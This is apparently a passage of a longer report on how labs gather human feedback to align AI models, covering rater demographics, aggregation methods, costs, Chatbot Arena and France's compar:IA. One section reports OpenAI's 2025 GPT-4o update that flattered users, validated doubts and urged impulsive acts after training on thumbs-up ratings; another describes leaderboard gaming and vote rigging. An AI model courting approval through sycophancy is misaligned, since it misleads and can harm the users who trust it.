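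Both forecasts could still mislead anyone concerned with alignment, because they group all human feedback together. Suppose a lab used to spend $10 million a year on human judgments of harm and $10 million on programming data. It now has a model make most of the harm judgments, pays people $2 million to check them, and spends $40 million on environments for programming and office work. Its total spending on people's work has more than doubled, even though its spending on human oversight has fallen by four-fifths.

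## Whose judgments does the market collect?

A lab that orders human judgments of harm also decides, often unintentionally, whose idea of harm it will get. If it requires fluent English speakers with a degree who can start within days, it excludes most of the world's people.

Language and location largely determine whose judgments the market collects. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues wanted opinions on chatbots from as many countries as possible. They recruited English speakers through Prolific, where most workers outside the US and UK lived in Europe or North America. To spread participants more evenly across countries, they ran 33 separate national recruitments, and ended up with 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The group was still disproportionately white, Western and educated. Less ambitious projects take whoever is available, which is why the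 550 raters in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) came mostly from the US and UK.

Entrance tests select people by opinion as well as by skill. OpenAI chose the raters for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a rough cut-off of 75%. A careful applicant who disagrees with the researchers on three items in ten scores 70% and fails, just as a careless one might.

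Pay also affects who takes part, because the same hourly rate can be a good wage in one country and a poor one in another. A vendor that pays one low rate everywhere will mostly get people with few better offers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a public dataset for which Meta paid raters $28 to $90 an hour depending on their country and education.

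### The raters on record

OpenAI published more about the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT than most developers have since published about theirs. Of the 19 who answered a survey, most were under 35, most had a degree, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) tested language models with questions from American opinion polls. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback leaned more towards the answers of liberal, educated and well-off Americans than its earlier models did. The contractors' education fits that pattern but doesn't prove that they caused it, since OpenAI's researchers also wrote the instructions and chose which applicants to hire.

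| Rater pool | Raters | Where they came from | Balanced by age, sex and ethnicity? | Individual ratings public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 | Mostly the US and Southeast Asia | No | No |
| Anthropic's assistant dataset (2022) | 115 | Mainly the US | No | No |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 75 countries of birth | Only the UK and US samples | Yes |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | A subset of 2,215 | Yes |

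The two balanced datasets are research projects. Outsiders know very little about the raters for commercial models in 2026. Vendors advertise how many people have signed up, but no large vendor appears to publish the age, nationality or education of the people who worked on a given project, and confidentiality clauses would probably prevent a vendor from doing so.

### What changes when different people rate

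In PRISM, people talked to chatbots about subjects they chose, including controversial ones, and scored answers from up to four of 21 models. The models' ranking depended on who took part. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences are due to chance, because random groups of 100 participants also disagreed a lot about which of the top ten models was best.

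Kirk and colleagues then simulated groups of 10 to 100 people choosing a model for everyone, and measured how much the rest of the population liked the choice. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that other people disliked, and all-male groups tended to choose worse for everyone else. In the US sample, 100 white participants chose worse for people who weren't white than 100 representative participants did, but slightly better for the population as a whole, so a lab that looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white panel.

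When American participants saw the most popular model alongside three others picked at random, they chose it 45% of the time, so they preferred one of the others more than half the time.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar spread of opinion in a survey of 15,000 people, nationally representative of five countries. Participants chose between four answers to everyday requests. For example, the answers to someone struggling with a loss might draw on their faith, be secular or fall somewhere in between. People's choices varied widely in every country, but the 21 language models in the study almost always gave English answers that leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Those answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

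Recruiting more varied raters can't fix the problem this uniformity causes, because raters can choose only from the answers in front of them, and those usually come from language models. In 60–80% of cases, none of a model's four answers reflected traditional values, or none reflected a concern for security. A devout rater who sees four secular answers will pick one of them, and the data will record a preference for a secular answer.

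Zhang and colleagues remedied this by asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single reply. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. Models trained on choices from these sets expressed a chosen value better than their original versions did 70–90% of the time, compared with about half the time for models trained on ordinary sets. An AI judge made the choices and scored the results, so the test shows what models can learn from such data, but not yet that real users are happier.

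The choice of raters matters less when the signs are obvious. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026), 321 people judged 1,198 Reddit posts from six communities, including veterans, fathers and non-binary people. Members of a community matched its overall verdict on whether a writer was distressed 82.3% of the time, and outsiders did so 80.5% of the time, a difference few labs would pay for special recruitment to gain.

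However, the researchers had picked most of those posts because they contained likely signs of distress. In the 240 posts drawn at random, the differences were larger. Fathers were much more likely than outsiders to see distress in other fathers' posts. Outsiders thought veterans were asking for support in 86.3% of cases, while veterans thought so in 62.7%, though that gap narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The community members also knew which forum each post came from and the outsiders didn't, so context may explain part of the advantage. If so, a lab could get some of the benefit by giving its raters more context.

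### Small gaps between groups, large ones between people

Differences between demographic groups are usually real but modest. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups of nearly equal size, defined by age, gender and ethnicity, to judge AI-generated images. A randomly chosen woman had a 0.55 probability of giving a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man, where 0.5 means no difference. The equivalent figure was 0.57 for Black and white raters, the largest ethnic gap, and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest groups, which is almost no difference.

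The gaps were wider for some content. Of the 450 images in the bias category, Black, South Asian and Latino raters each flagged 24 to 28 that a panel of everyone else would probably have passed. That is only about 6% of the category, but a company that released those images would offend the people they depict.

Knowing which person is rating helps predict their ratings far more than knowing their demographics. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could learn to predict 2,614 people's ratings of things like politeness and offensiveness. Adding each person's age, gender, race and education improved the predictions a little, while adding an anonymous ID number improved them much more. For people the model hadn't seen in training, the demographic details made almost no difference. Most of the improvement from demographic details had come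 from people with unusual combinations of traits, which worked like an ID number.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) supports the same conclusion. A statistical model using only the identities of the rater and the conversation explained 58.8% of the variation in safety ratings. Adding demographics and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. South Asian women reported more danger than white raters, and East Asian women reported less. These groups were small, so the effects of these particular combinations may not replicate.

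Even a demographic difference that is barely visible between two people can decide the verdict of a large pool drawn mostly from one group, because pooling many judgments cancels out individual quirks but not a lean the whole group shares. Suppose women call a borderline image harmful 55% of the time and men 45%. By majority vote, a panel of five women would call it harmful 59% of the time, and a panel of five men 41% of the time. With 1,001 people on each panel, the women would almost always call it harmful and the men almost never would.

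### Why a thousand raters can count as twenty

Survey statisticians have a formula for pools like this. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of r, then n raters are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. An "error" here is the difference between a rater's judgment and what the lab wants to know, which might be the correct answer or the average opinion of its users. The table uses a correlation of 0.05, which is low enough that nobody would notice it by comparing two raters.

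| Raters | Worth, if all come from one source | Worth, if they come equally from five unrelated sources |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 99 |

Raters from a single source never count as more than 1/r, or 20, independent raters, no matter how many the lab adds, so a hundred people from five unrelated sources provide more information than ten thousand from one.

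The correlation of 0.05 is only an illustration, and no vendor appears to have published a measured one. At 0.01, a thousand raters would give as much information as 91 independent ones. A lab could estimate the correlation by sending the same items to several vendors and to a representative sample of its users.

Shared backgrounds are only one cause of correlated errors. A vendor's raters also take the same entrance test, go through the same training and learn what the same reviewers will accept. Demographic quotas don't remove those influences. Switching vendors may also help less than the table suggests, because raters often work for several vendors at once and the lab usually gives all the vendors the same brief.

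The same arithmetic applies across the industry. If five labs each hire 1,000 raters from the same vendor, all 5,000 are equivalent to about 20 independent raters, no more than each lab has alone. If each lab used a different, unrelated vendor, the total would be 98. Users could escape one vendor's blind spot by switching chatbots, and a lab might notice its own by comparing its model with a rival's. Both are harder when the labs share a vendor, because the rival's model probably has the same blind spot.

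Zhang and colleagues found that 21 models gave uniform answers. This could be because labs drew on similar raters, but the models also learned from similar text, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

### What experts add and leave out

Labs are now paying for credentials, which should improve judgments of fact. A housing lawyer will judge a chatbot's description of a tenant's rights more accurately than 20 people off the street. But a law degree gives no special authority on whether the chatbot should encourage the tenant to fight or settle. Only about one American adult in 200 is a lawyer, so a lab that has lawyers grade the whole answer gets a narrow group's views on conflict, risk and tone along with their legal knowledge.

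There is little direct evidence on this, because the published comparisons concern safety specialists, not the professionals that Mercor supplies. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work. The majority verdict of the other 104 differed from that of the chatbot developer's safety experts on 34% of the conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%.

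The specialists in Rastogi and colleagues' study erred in the opposite direction. Raters trained in the safety policy passed many images, especially biased ones, that the diverse panel considered harmful. The study's design exaggerates this result. The researchers chose images on which the policy raters had disagreed and prioritized those that a majority had rated "safe", so the sample contained many likely misses. They also used the higher of two harm scores, one for harm to the rater and one for harm to others.

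So specialists aren't reliably stricter or more lenient than the public. A lab that uses them can't correct for the difference just by adjusting a threshold, and also has to ask some ordinary people.

A sensible arrangement would have experts grade the rubric criteria that have a right answer and a broader group grade the rest. This takes more work to organise, since two groups have to read each answer. Even then, people without medical knowledge may not understand a choice such as how bluntly to describe the side effects of chemotherapy until an expert explains it.

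### How minority views drop out

Even a varied pool of raters can produce a one-sided dataset. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, developers usually train the reward model to predict the majority's label, and they remove or give less weight to items that cause a lot of disagreement.

Suppose a fifth of the public finds a certain kind of joke harmful. If three random raters judge each joke and the majority decides, only about 10% of the jokes are labeled "harmful". With five raters, the share falls to 6%, so paying for more votes makes the minority's view less visible. If the vendor instead keeps only the jokes on which all three raters agree, just 1.5% of the remaining jokes have the label, even though everyone followed the rules.

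The standard reward model adds to the problem because it gives each answer a single score meant to apply to everyone. It can learn that a joke is slightly unpopular, but not that most people enjoy it and some find it degrading.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the method of combining ratings matters. The researchers had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, with about three people per answer. Raters gave different scores to the same answer in about 85% of cases. They then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, combined in five ways.

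| How the ratings were combined | Average fall in toxicity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 |
| Take the average | 22.9 |
| Take the majority | 15.8 |
| Use only the first rater | 14.6 |
| Keep only unanimous items | 3.9 |

Training on only the unanimous items did worst partly because there were so few of them. Keeping every rating also gave the models about three times as many labels as majority voting did. But averaging, which leaves one label per answer just as majority voting does, did nearly as well as keeping every rating. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from recording how strongly people objected. Another model scored the toxicity, so the experiment shows that the trained models became less toxic, but it doesn't show whether minorities found them more acceptable.

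If a lab stores each rating with an anonymous ID, it can see whether a 60–40 split reflects disagreement between groups or within them. It can also give a group more weight later without paying for new labels. This works only if several people judge the same item. Each prompt had one rater in both PRISM and Anthropic's 2022 dataset, while Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each.

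Detailed records also put raters at risk. An ID linked to someone's age, religion, town and views on abortion may be enough to identify them, and the break-in at Mercor showed that vendors can lose such files.

Some disagreements between groups aren't worth preserving. If two groups disagree only because they interpret "helpful" differently, the lab should rewrite the question before concluding that they want different chatbots. Individual ratings also let the lab go back and ask people what they meant.

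### Is breadth worth paying for?

A representative sample of the public is no use for some orders, such as checking a proof. It can even do harm when a developer has a good reason to set a rule and wants raters to apply it. Kirk and colleagues, who collected PRISM to widen participation, accept that some preferences may be bad to follow. For example, people may like a chatbot that pretends to be human, although there is evidence that this can hurt them.

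The next objection is cost. Suppose a lab wants 1,000 Americans to spend 40 minutes each judging 20 pairs of answers. It could take whoever signs up first (a convenience sample) or reserve places by age, sex, ethnicity and education (a quota sample). The estimate below is based on pay of $12 an hour, triple pay for the hardest-to-fill fifth of places, and a platform fee of one-third.

| | Convenience sample | Quota sample |
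|---|---|---|
| Pay | $8,000 | $11,200 |
| Platform fee | $2,667 | $3,733 |
| Extra recruiting (40 staff hours at $75) | $0 | $3,000 |
| Total | $10,667 | $17,933 |
| Cost per judgment | $0.53 | $0.90 |

On these assumptions, quotas add about 70% to the cost. Published pay rates suggest they could add more. PRISM paid participants £9 an hour, or roughly $11. Rastogi and colleagues, who had to fill 30 groups equally, paid $22.50 for an average of 37 minutes, or about $36 an hour. Their raters also looked at disturbing images, though, so the quotas may explain only part of the difference. A probability sample, in which the survey company picks people at random instead of waiting for volunteers, would cost still more, and so would each extra language.

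A cheaper option is to take the convenience sample and give more weight to underrepresented groups. If a group makes up 20% of the public but only 5% of the sample, each member's rating counts about four times as much. The 1,000 raters then give about as much statistical precision as 680 equally weighted ones. Weighting therefore costs about $16 per effective rater, compared with $18 for quotas.

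The problem with weighting is that 50 people then represent a fifth of the country. Their answers have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, compared with 7 for the 200 people a quota sample would include. And if the few older people on a crowd platform are unusually keen on technology, weighting will give their enthusiasm more influence on the result. Quotas have the same weakness, though the recruiter has to look beyond the first few volunteers.

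Asking a model to imitate the missing groups would be cheaper still, but so far it works badly. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small Gemma model which group to speak for, the correlation between its harm scores and that group's rose from 0.02 to about 0.23, which is still weak. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that such instructions make the imitation better for some groups and worse for others. Larger models may do better, but a lab would need ratings from the real groups to find out.

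The extra $7,266 for quotas is small in absolute terms, equal to about 18 hours of a lawyer's time at the top advertised rate. A large lab could easily afford an occasional balanced panel on questions of harm or politics, but the cost would add up if every routine comparison needed one.

A harder objection is that developers choose the values no matter who rates the answers. They write the instructions, pick the prompts, decide which answers people see and settle what to do when raters disagree. Ali and colleagues' results partly support this. Models trained on women's ratings instead of men's, or on liberals' instead of conservatives', differed by about 3 to 5 percentage points on the quality in question. Keeping every rating instead of taking the majority vote made a difference of 8.4 points. The raters' identity still had an effect when the developer's choices stayed the same, so it still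 matters who rates. But a lab that pays for a balanced panel and trains on the majority vote may lose much of the range of opinion it paid for.

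## Could users, volunteers or public bodies supply feedback instead?

Labs can get feedback from a wide range of people without buying it. Chatbot users rate answers, volunteers have built public datasets, and the French government runs a website where anyone can vote for the better of two answers. These people are unpaid, but somebody still has to pay for the models, software and checking.

Finding someone to pay for feedback is hard because it is close to what economists call a public good. One developer can use it without leaving less for the others, and whoever publishes it can't easily make them pay. Suppose a set of safety judgments costs $1 million to collect and is worth $300,000 to each of ten developers. The set is worth $3 million in total, but no developer would pay for it alone. If all ten split the cost equally, each pays $100,000 and gains $200,000 overall. If one refuses and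 the other nine pay, it gains the full $300,000, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Labs usually avoid this problem by keeping their feedback secret, so each has to collect its own.

The table applies the four tests from the start of this report to the alternatives.

| Source | Checking quality | Supply and cost | Survival | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | Hard, because every user asks something different | Vast and nearly free, but only for companies with many users | Lasts as long as the product | Broad, though only some users bother to rate |
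| Volunteer datasets | Volunteers check each other | Free labour | Ends when organisers or volunteers lose interest | Often narrow |
| Commercial voting sites | Votes reward style as well as substance | Millions of free votes | Depends on the labs' budgets | Mostly unknown |
| Public services | Same problem with style | Free votes, with taxpayers covering the rest | Depends on public budgets | Unknown unless users give personal details |

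### Users who rate as they go

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions. But users have no particular reason to choose carefully, and the usual checks don't work on them. A company can't insert gold questions when users decide what to ask, and it can't require anyone to judge the same answers twice.

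Cai and Li's solution is to take the two answers from different models, one known to be stronger. Careful users should pick the stronger model's answer more often than not, while someone who clicks at random will pick it half the time:

P(user picks the stronger model) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

Here η is the share of choices the user pays attention to, and μ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer the stronger model. For one pair of models in the paper, μ was 74%. Over 50 choices, a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model 37 times on average, a half-attentive one 31 times and a random clicker 25 times. Individual results vary by chance, so if the company kept everyone who picked the stronger model at least 34 times, it would reject about 13% of fully attentive users and keep about 23% of half-attentive ones.

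Cai and Li's experiments used 400 simulated users and no real ones. Each simulated user made 50 choices, with a reward model standing in for a careful person. In the main tests, dropping the fifth of users who seemed least attentive raised the trained model's win rate against its original version by one to six percentage points. Dropping them made no difference when both answers came from the same model.

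Real people would be harder to classify, because the method as tested assumes that all attentive users favour the stronger model at the same average rate. It would classify someone who likes the weaker model's shorter answers as inattentive, and could classify someone who judges only by length as attentive. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their questions into account, which would help more with differences in subject than in taste.

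The company also needs to know μ, which Cai and Li propose estimating by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples. With 50 examples, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, as large as the gap between a fully attentive user and a half-attentive one. The company would therefore still have to pay for a fair amount of labeling to use the free data.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

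Attentive users can also reward the wrong thing. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thinks the ratings probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI says only that each change "may have played a part".

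OpenAI's checks missed the flattery partly because they also relied on users' reactions. Before the release, the company gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and followed the users' feedback instead. It later called this the wrong decision.

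More ratings wouldn't have helped, because a thumbs-up records how an answer felt at the time. Someone who quits a job on a chatbot's encouragement may regret it months after rating the answer. OpenAI already had plenty of users, 500 million a week according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a thousand had compared one pair of answers each week, the company would have had 500,000 comparisons a week, worth $250,000 at $0.50 each, but they would still have reflected any bias that most of those users shared.

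Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky, according to a comment reproduced in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*. The risk seems smaller if a lab uses the ratings only to choose which conversations to examine. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so paid raters could read a sample of those conversations to find out what. They would also need to read some conversations that got a thumbs-up, since the flattery would be there.

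User feedback doesn't help developers who have no users. OpenAI has no obligation to share its ratings, and a university lab with a few hundred testers can't collect anything comparable. If free ratings replaced bought ones, the companies with the most popular chatbots would gain an advantage that their rivals couldn't buy from a vendor.

### Volunteers who build a dataset

OpenAssistant, organised by the German non-profit LAION, was the best-known attempt to give everyone the same data. Volunteers wrote both sides of the conversations and rated one another's messages, and anyone could use the results. According to the project's 2023 paper, more than 13,500 volunteers contributed about 161,000 messages in 35 languages and some 461,000 quality ratings.

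That is an average of 34 ratings each, but a keen minority did far more than the rest, so their values and interests had the most influence. In a survey of 226 contributors, 89% were men, and the median age was 26. Although the messages were in 35 languages, more than 70% were in English or Spanish. The organisers ended the project later in 2023. The data remain available, but they contain no feedback on the answers that labs' latest models give.

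### A business built on free votes

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula, and labs cite the ranking when they release a model. Voters get free use of the models instead of pay.

The project became a company, now called Arena, in April 2025, and that September it began selling detailed analysis of its users' votes. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December to $100 million the following June, and that people had submitted more than 10 million comparisons by then. Paid raters would have charged about $5 million for these at $0.50 each, so clients are presumably paying mostly for the analysis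 and for a ranking that other people trust.

Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026), and at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The later valuation is about 31 times the company's annualised revenue, while Mercor's is about 10 times its own. One likely reason is that Mercor pays its raters, while Arena's voters work for free.

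Platforms that rely on free labour can still fail. Yupp, a rival to Arena that also collected people's votes on models, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million. Arena's customers pay for what they use and can stop at any time. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says it competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale, so a cut in the labs' spending would hurt it too.

### The dispute over the Arena ranking

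*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million Arena comparisons and accused the site of favouring large companies. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. A company that tests many versions can publish only the best score, which will be partly luck. To measure the luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of error of about 20 points either way. With 27 identical copies and the same margins, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. On Arena's scale, a model with a 20-point lead over another wins about 53% of the votes between them.

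Arena replied that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for. It estimated the gain from luck at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also promised to state its testing rules more clearly, mark the models it retires, and label some scores "provisional" if a company had tested more than ten versions at once. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the site's first replies had not addressed the main point, that companies could hide their worse scores.

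New votes do remove the luck, but developers still have the advantage of choosing, from dozens of versions, the one that Arena's voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. Whether it is a benefit depends on how well the votes reflect what is good for people. Users also liked the GPT-4o update, even though it was sycophantic.

Who gets the data matters more for training than who tops the ranking. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Developers that run their own models see every question visitors send to those models. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Even so, volunteers are giving much of their work to companies that could easily afford to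 pay for it.

Singh and colleagues also found that the data are valuable. When they raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a set of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that an AI judge scored those answers, so the result doesn't show how people would have voted.

Arena's votes have other weaknesses. Surge AI checked 500 and disagreed with 52%. Surge sells paid ratings, so it has an interest in making free ones look bad. Random voting would produce about 50% disagreement if every vote had a clear winner, so the result suggests that either Surge's sample was unusual or its staff and Arena's voters wanted different things.

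Cheating is a more serious concern. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attack and found that a few hundred false votes could improve a model's rank. A vendor can at least refuse to pay a rater who cheats, but a free site has no pay to withhold, and someone who wants to promote a model has a reason to cheat without being paid.

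### A public service in France

The French government has run its own version, compar:IA, since October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that by February 2026 the service had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the data in French. The Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate, DINUM, fund it. Google, Microsoft and other companies donated computing credits at first, but the service now pays for the models it uses, which makes it less dependent on the companies it ranks.

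Users of compar:IA need no account and are not paid, and the French government publishes the data. The dataset page lists more than 675,000 paired answers and about 208,000 preferences. This is a real contribution for French, which made up only 1.5% of the conversations in one large public dataset.

However, some of the published data can't be used for training, because the licence lets people use answers from proprietary models and some open-weight ones only for analysis and evaluation. In February, 29 of the site's 104 models were proprietary. If the site paired all its models equally often, nearly half the comparisons would include at least one answer from a proprietary model. It is also hard to tell who uses the data. By February, 778 people had requested access through the main hosting site. Of the 25 who answered a survey, eight said they used the data to train models.

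Voters on compar:IA partly reward presentation. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French votes that had a clear winner and estimated how style was related to winning, after allowing for which model wrote the answer. Between otherwise evenly matched answers, the one with moderately more bold text (one standard deviation) had a 52.6% chance of winning, or 11% better odds. A similar difference in variety of vocabulary gave a 53.9% chance.

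These effects are small for a single vote, but they add up in a ranking. Adjusting for all the measured features of style moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside benchmarks and didn't find that the adjusted one measured ability better. Bold text may help people find what they need, and if so, a ranking that corrects for it ignores part of what makes an answer good. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

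compar:IA has almost no information about its voters because it doesn't ask for their age, job or education. It has spread through schools and universities, and a national digital-skills programme was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. Students may well have far more influence than pensioners, and nobody can correct for this without knowing who voted. Research datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment record these details, but they are one-off collections, while compar:IA is ongoing.

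How long the service keeps running depends on the government. IRCAI (2025), a UNESCO-backed AI research centre, lists funding among the project's needs. Termignon and colleagues describe plans to extend the service to other European languages, starting with Danish, and eventually to share control between countries. That would spread the cost and make the service less vulnerable to one country's budget cuts.

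### Who would pay, and who would choose the questions?

In *The future of open human feedback* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues look for ways to keep an open feedback system going without relying on goodwill alone. They draw on open-source software, citizen science (in which members of the public help with research) and other projects that volunteers build together. They propose linking groups of users to specialised models. Users' feedback would improve the model they use, giving them a reason to supply more, and would also go into a general pool open to everyone.

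A group of nurses, for example, might correct a model that drafts their notes because next month's version would save them time. This partly solves the free-rider problem, since the nurses benefit even if nobody else contributes. But it works best for people who already use AI and share a task. It would collect fewer judgments from people who avoid chatbots, though chatbots may affect them too. Users could also train their own model to flatter them, and the pool would then pass the flattery on to others.

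Public money could fill such gaps at a modest price. The previous section estimated that a balanced sample costs about $0.90 per judgment, so a million judgments in each of ten countries would cost roughly $9 million. Mercor was paying its contractors that much every two or three days in August 2026. Expert judgments cost much more. At $42.50 for each ten-minute judgment, a million judgments by physicists would cost $42.5 million. A public body could therefore more easily afford to ask ordinary people about harm or political bias than to have experts check difficult science.

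Governments could pay for feedback from taxes or require AI developers to contribute. A compulsory levy would stop developers from waiting for one another to pay, which a voluntary fund can't do. A voluntary fund could instead encourage developers to join by giving members the data a year before everyone else. Early access would be worth paying for because feedback goes out of date as models change, but the data would be less useful by the time outsiders got it.

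Funders may want to choose the questions. A ministry has an interest in how chatbots describe its policies, and labs on a governing board might not want to fund questions that embarrass them. An independent board could publish its rules for choosing questions and draw some at random from those the public submits. At compar:IA, users write their own prompts, which limits official influence, but about a third of the prompts concern science and education, and Termignon and colleagues say that law, healthcare and office work get little coverage.

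A public body would also have to decide how much to publish. Developers could train on a published safety test, so the body could release most of its judgments and keep some questions secret for checking finished models. Outsiders would then have to trust the body's handling of the secret questions, so its independence from both governments and labs would matter more.

Privacy limits what an open system can collect. Before publishing conversations, compar:IA uses a language model to check them for personal information and removes the roughly 5% in which it finds any. Users also hold back because they know strangers may read what they write. The flattery in GPT-4o was most dangerous in conversations about mental health, relationships and major decisions, which people are least likely to have on a public website. Termignon and colleagues suggest adding specialised sites with selected participants,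 explicit consent and restricted access. These sites could collect judgments that people won't make in public, but only approved developers could use them.
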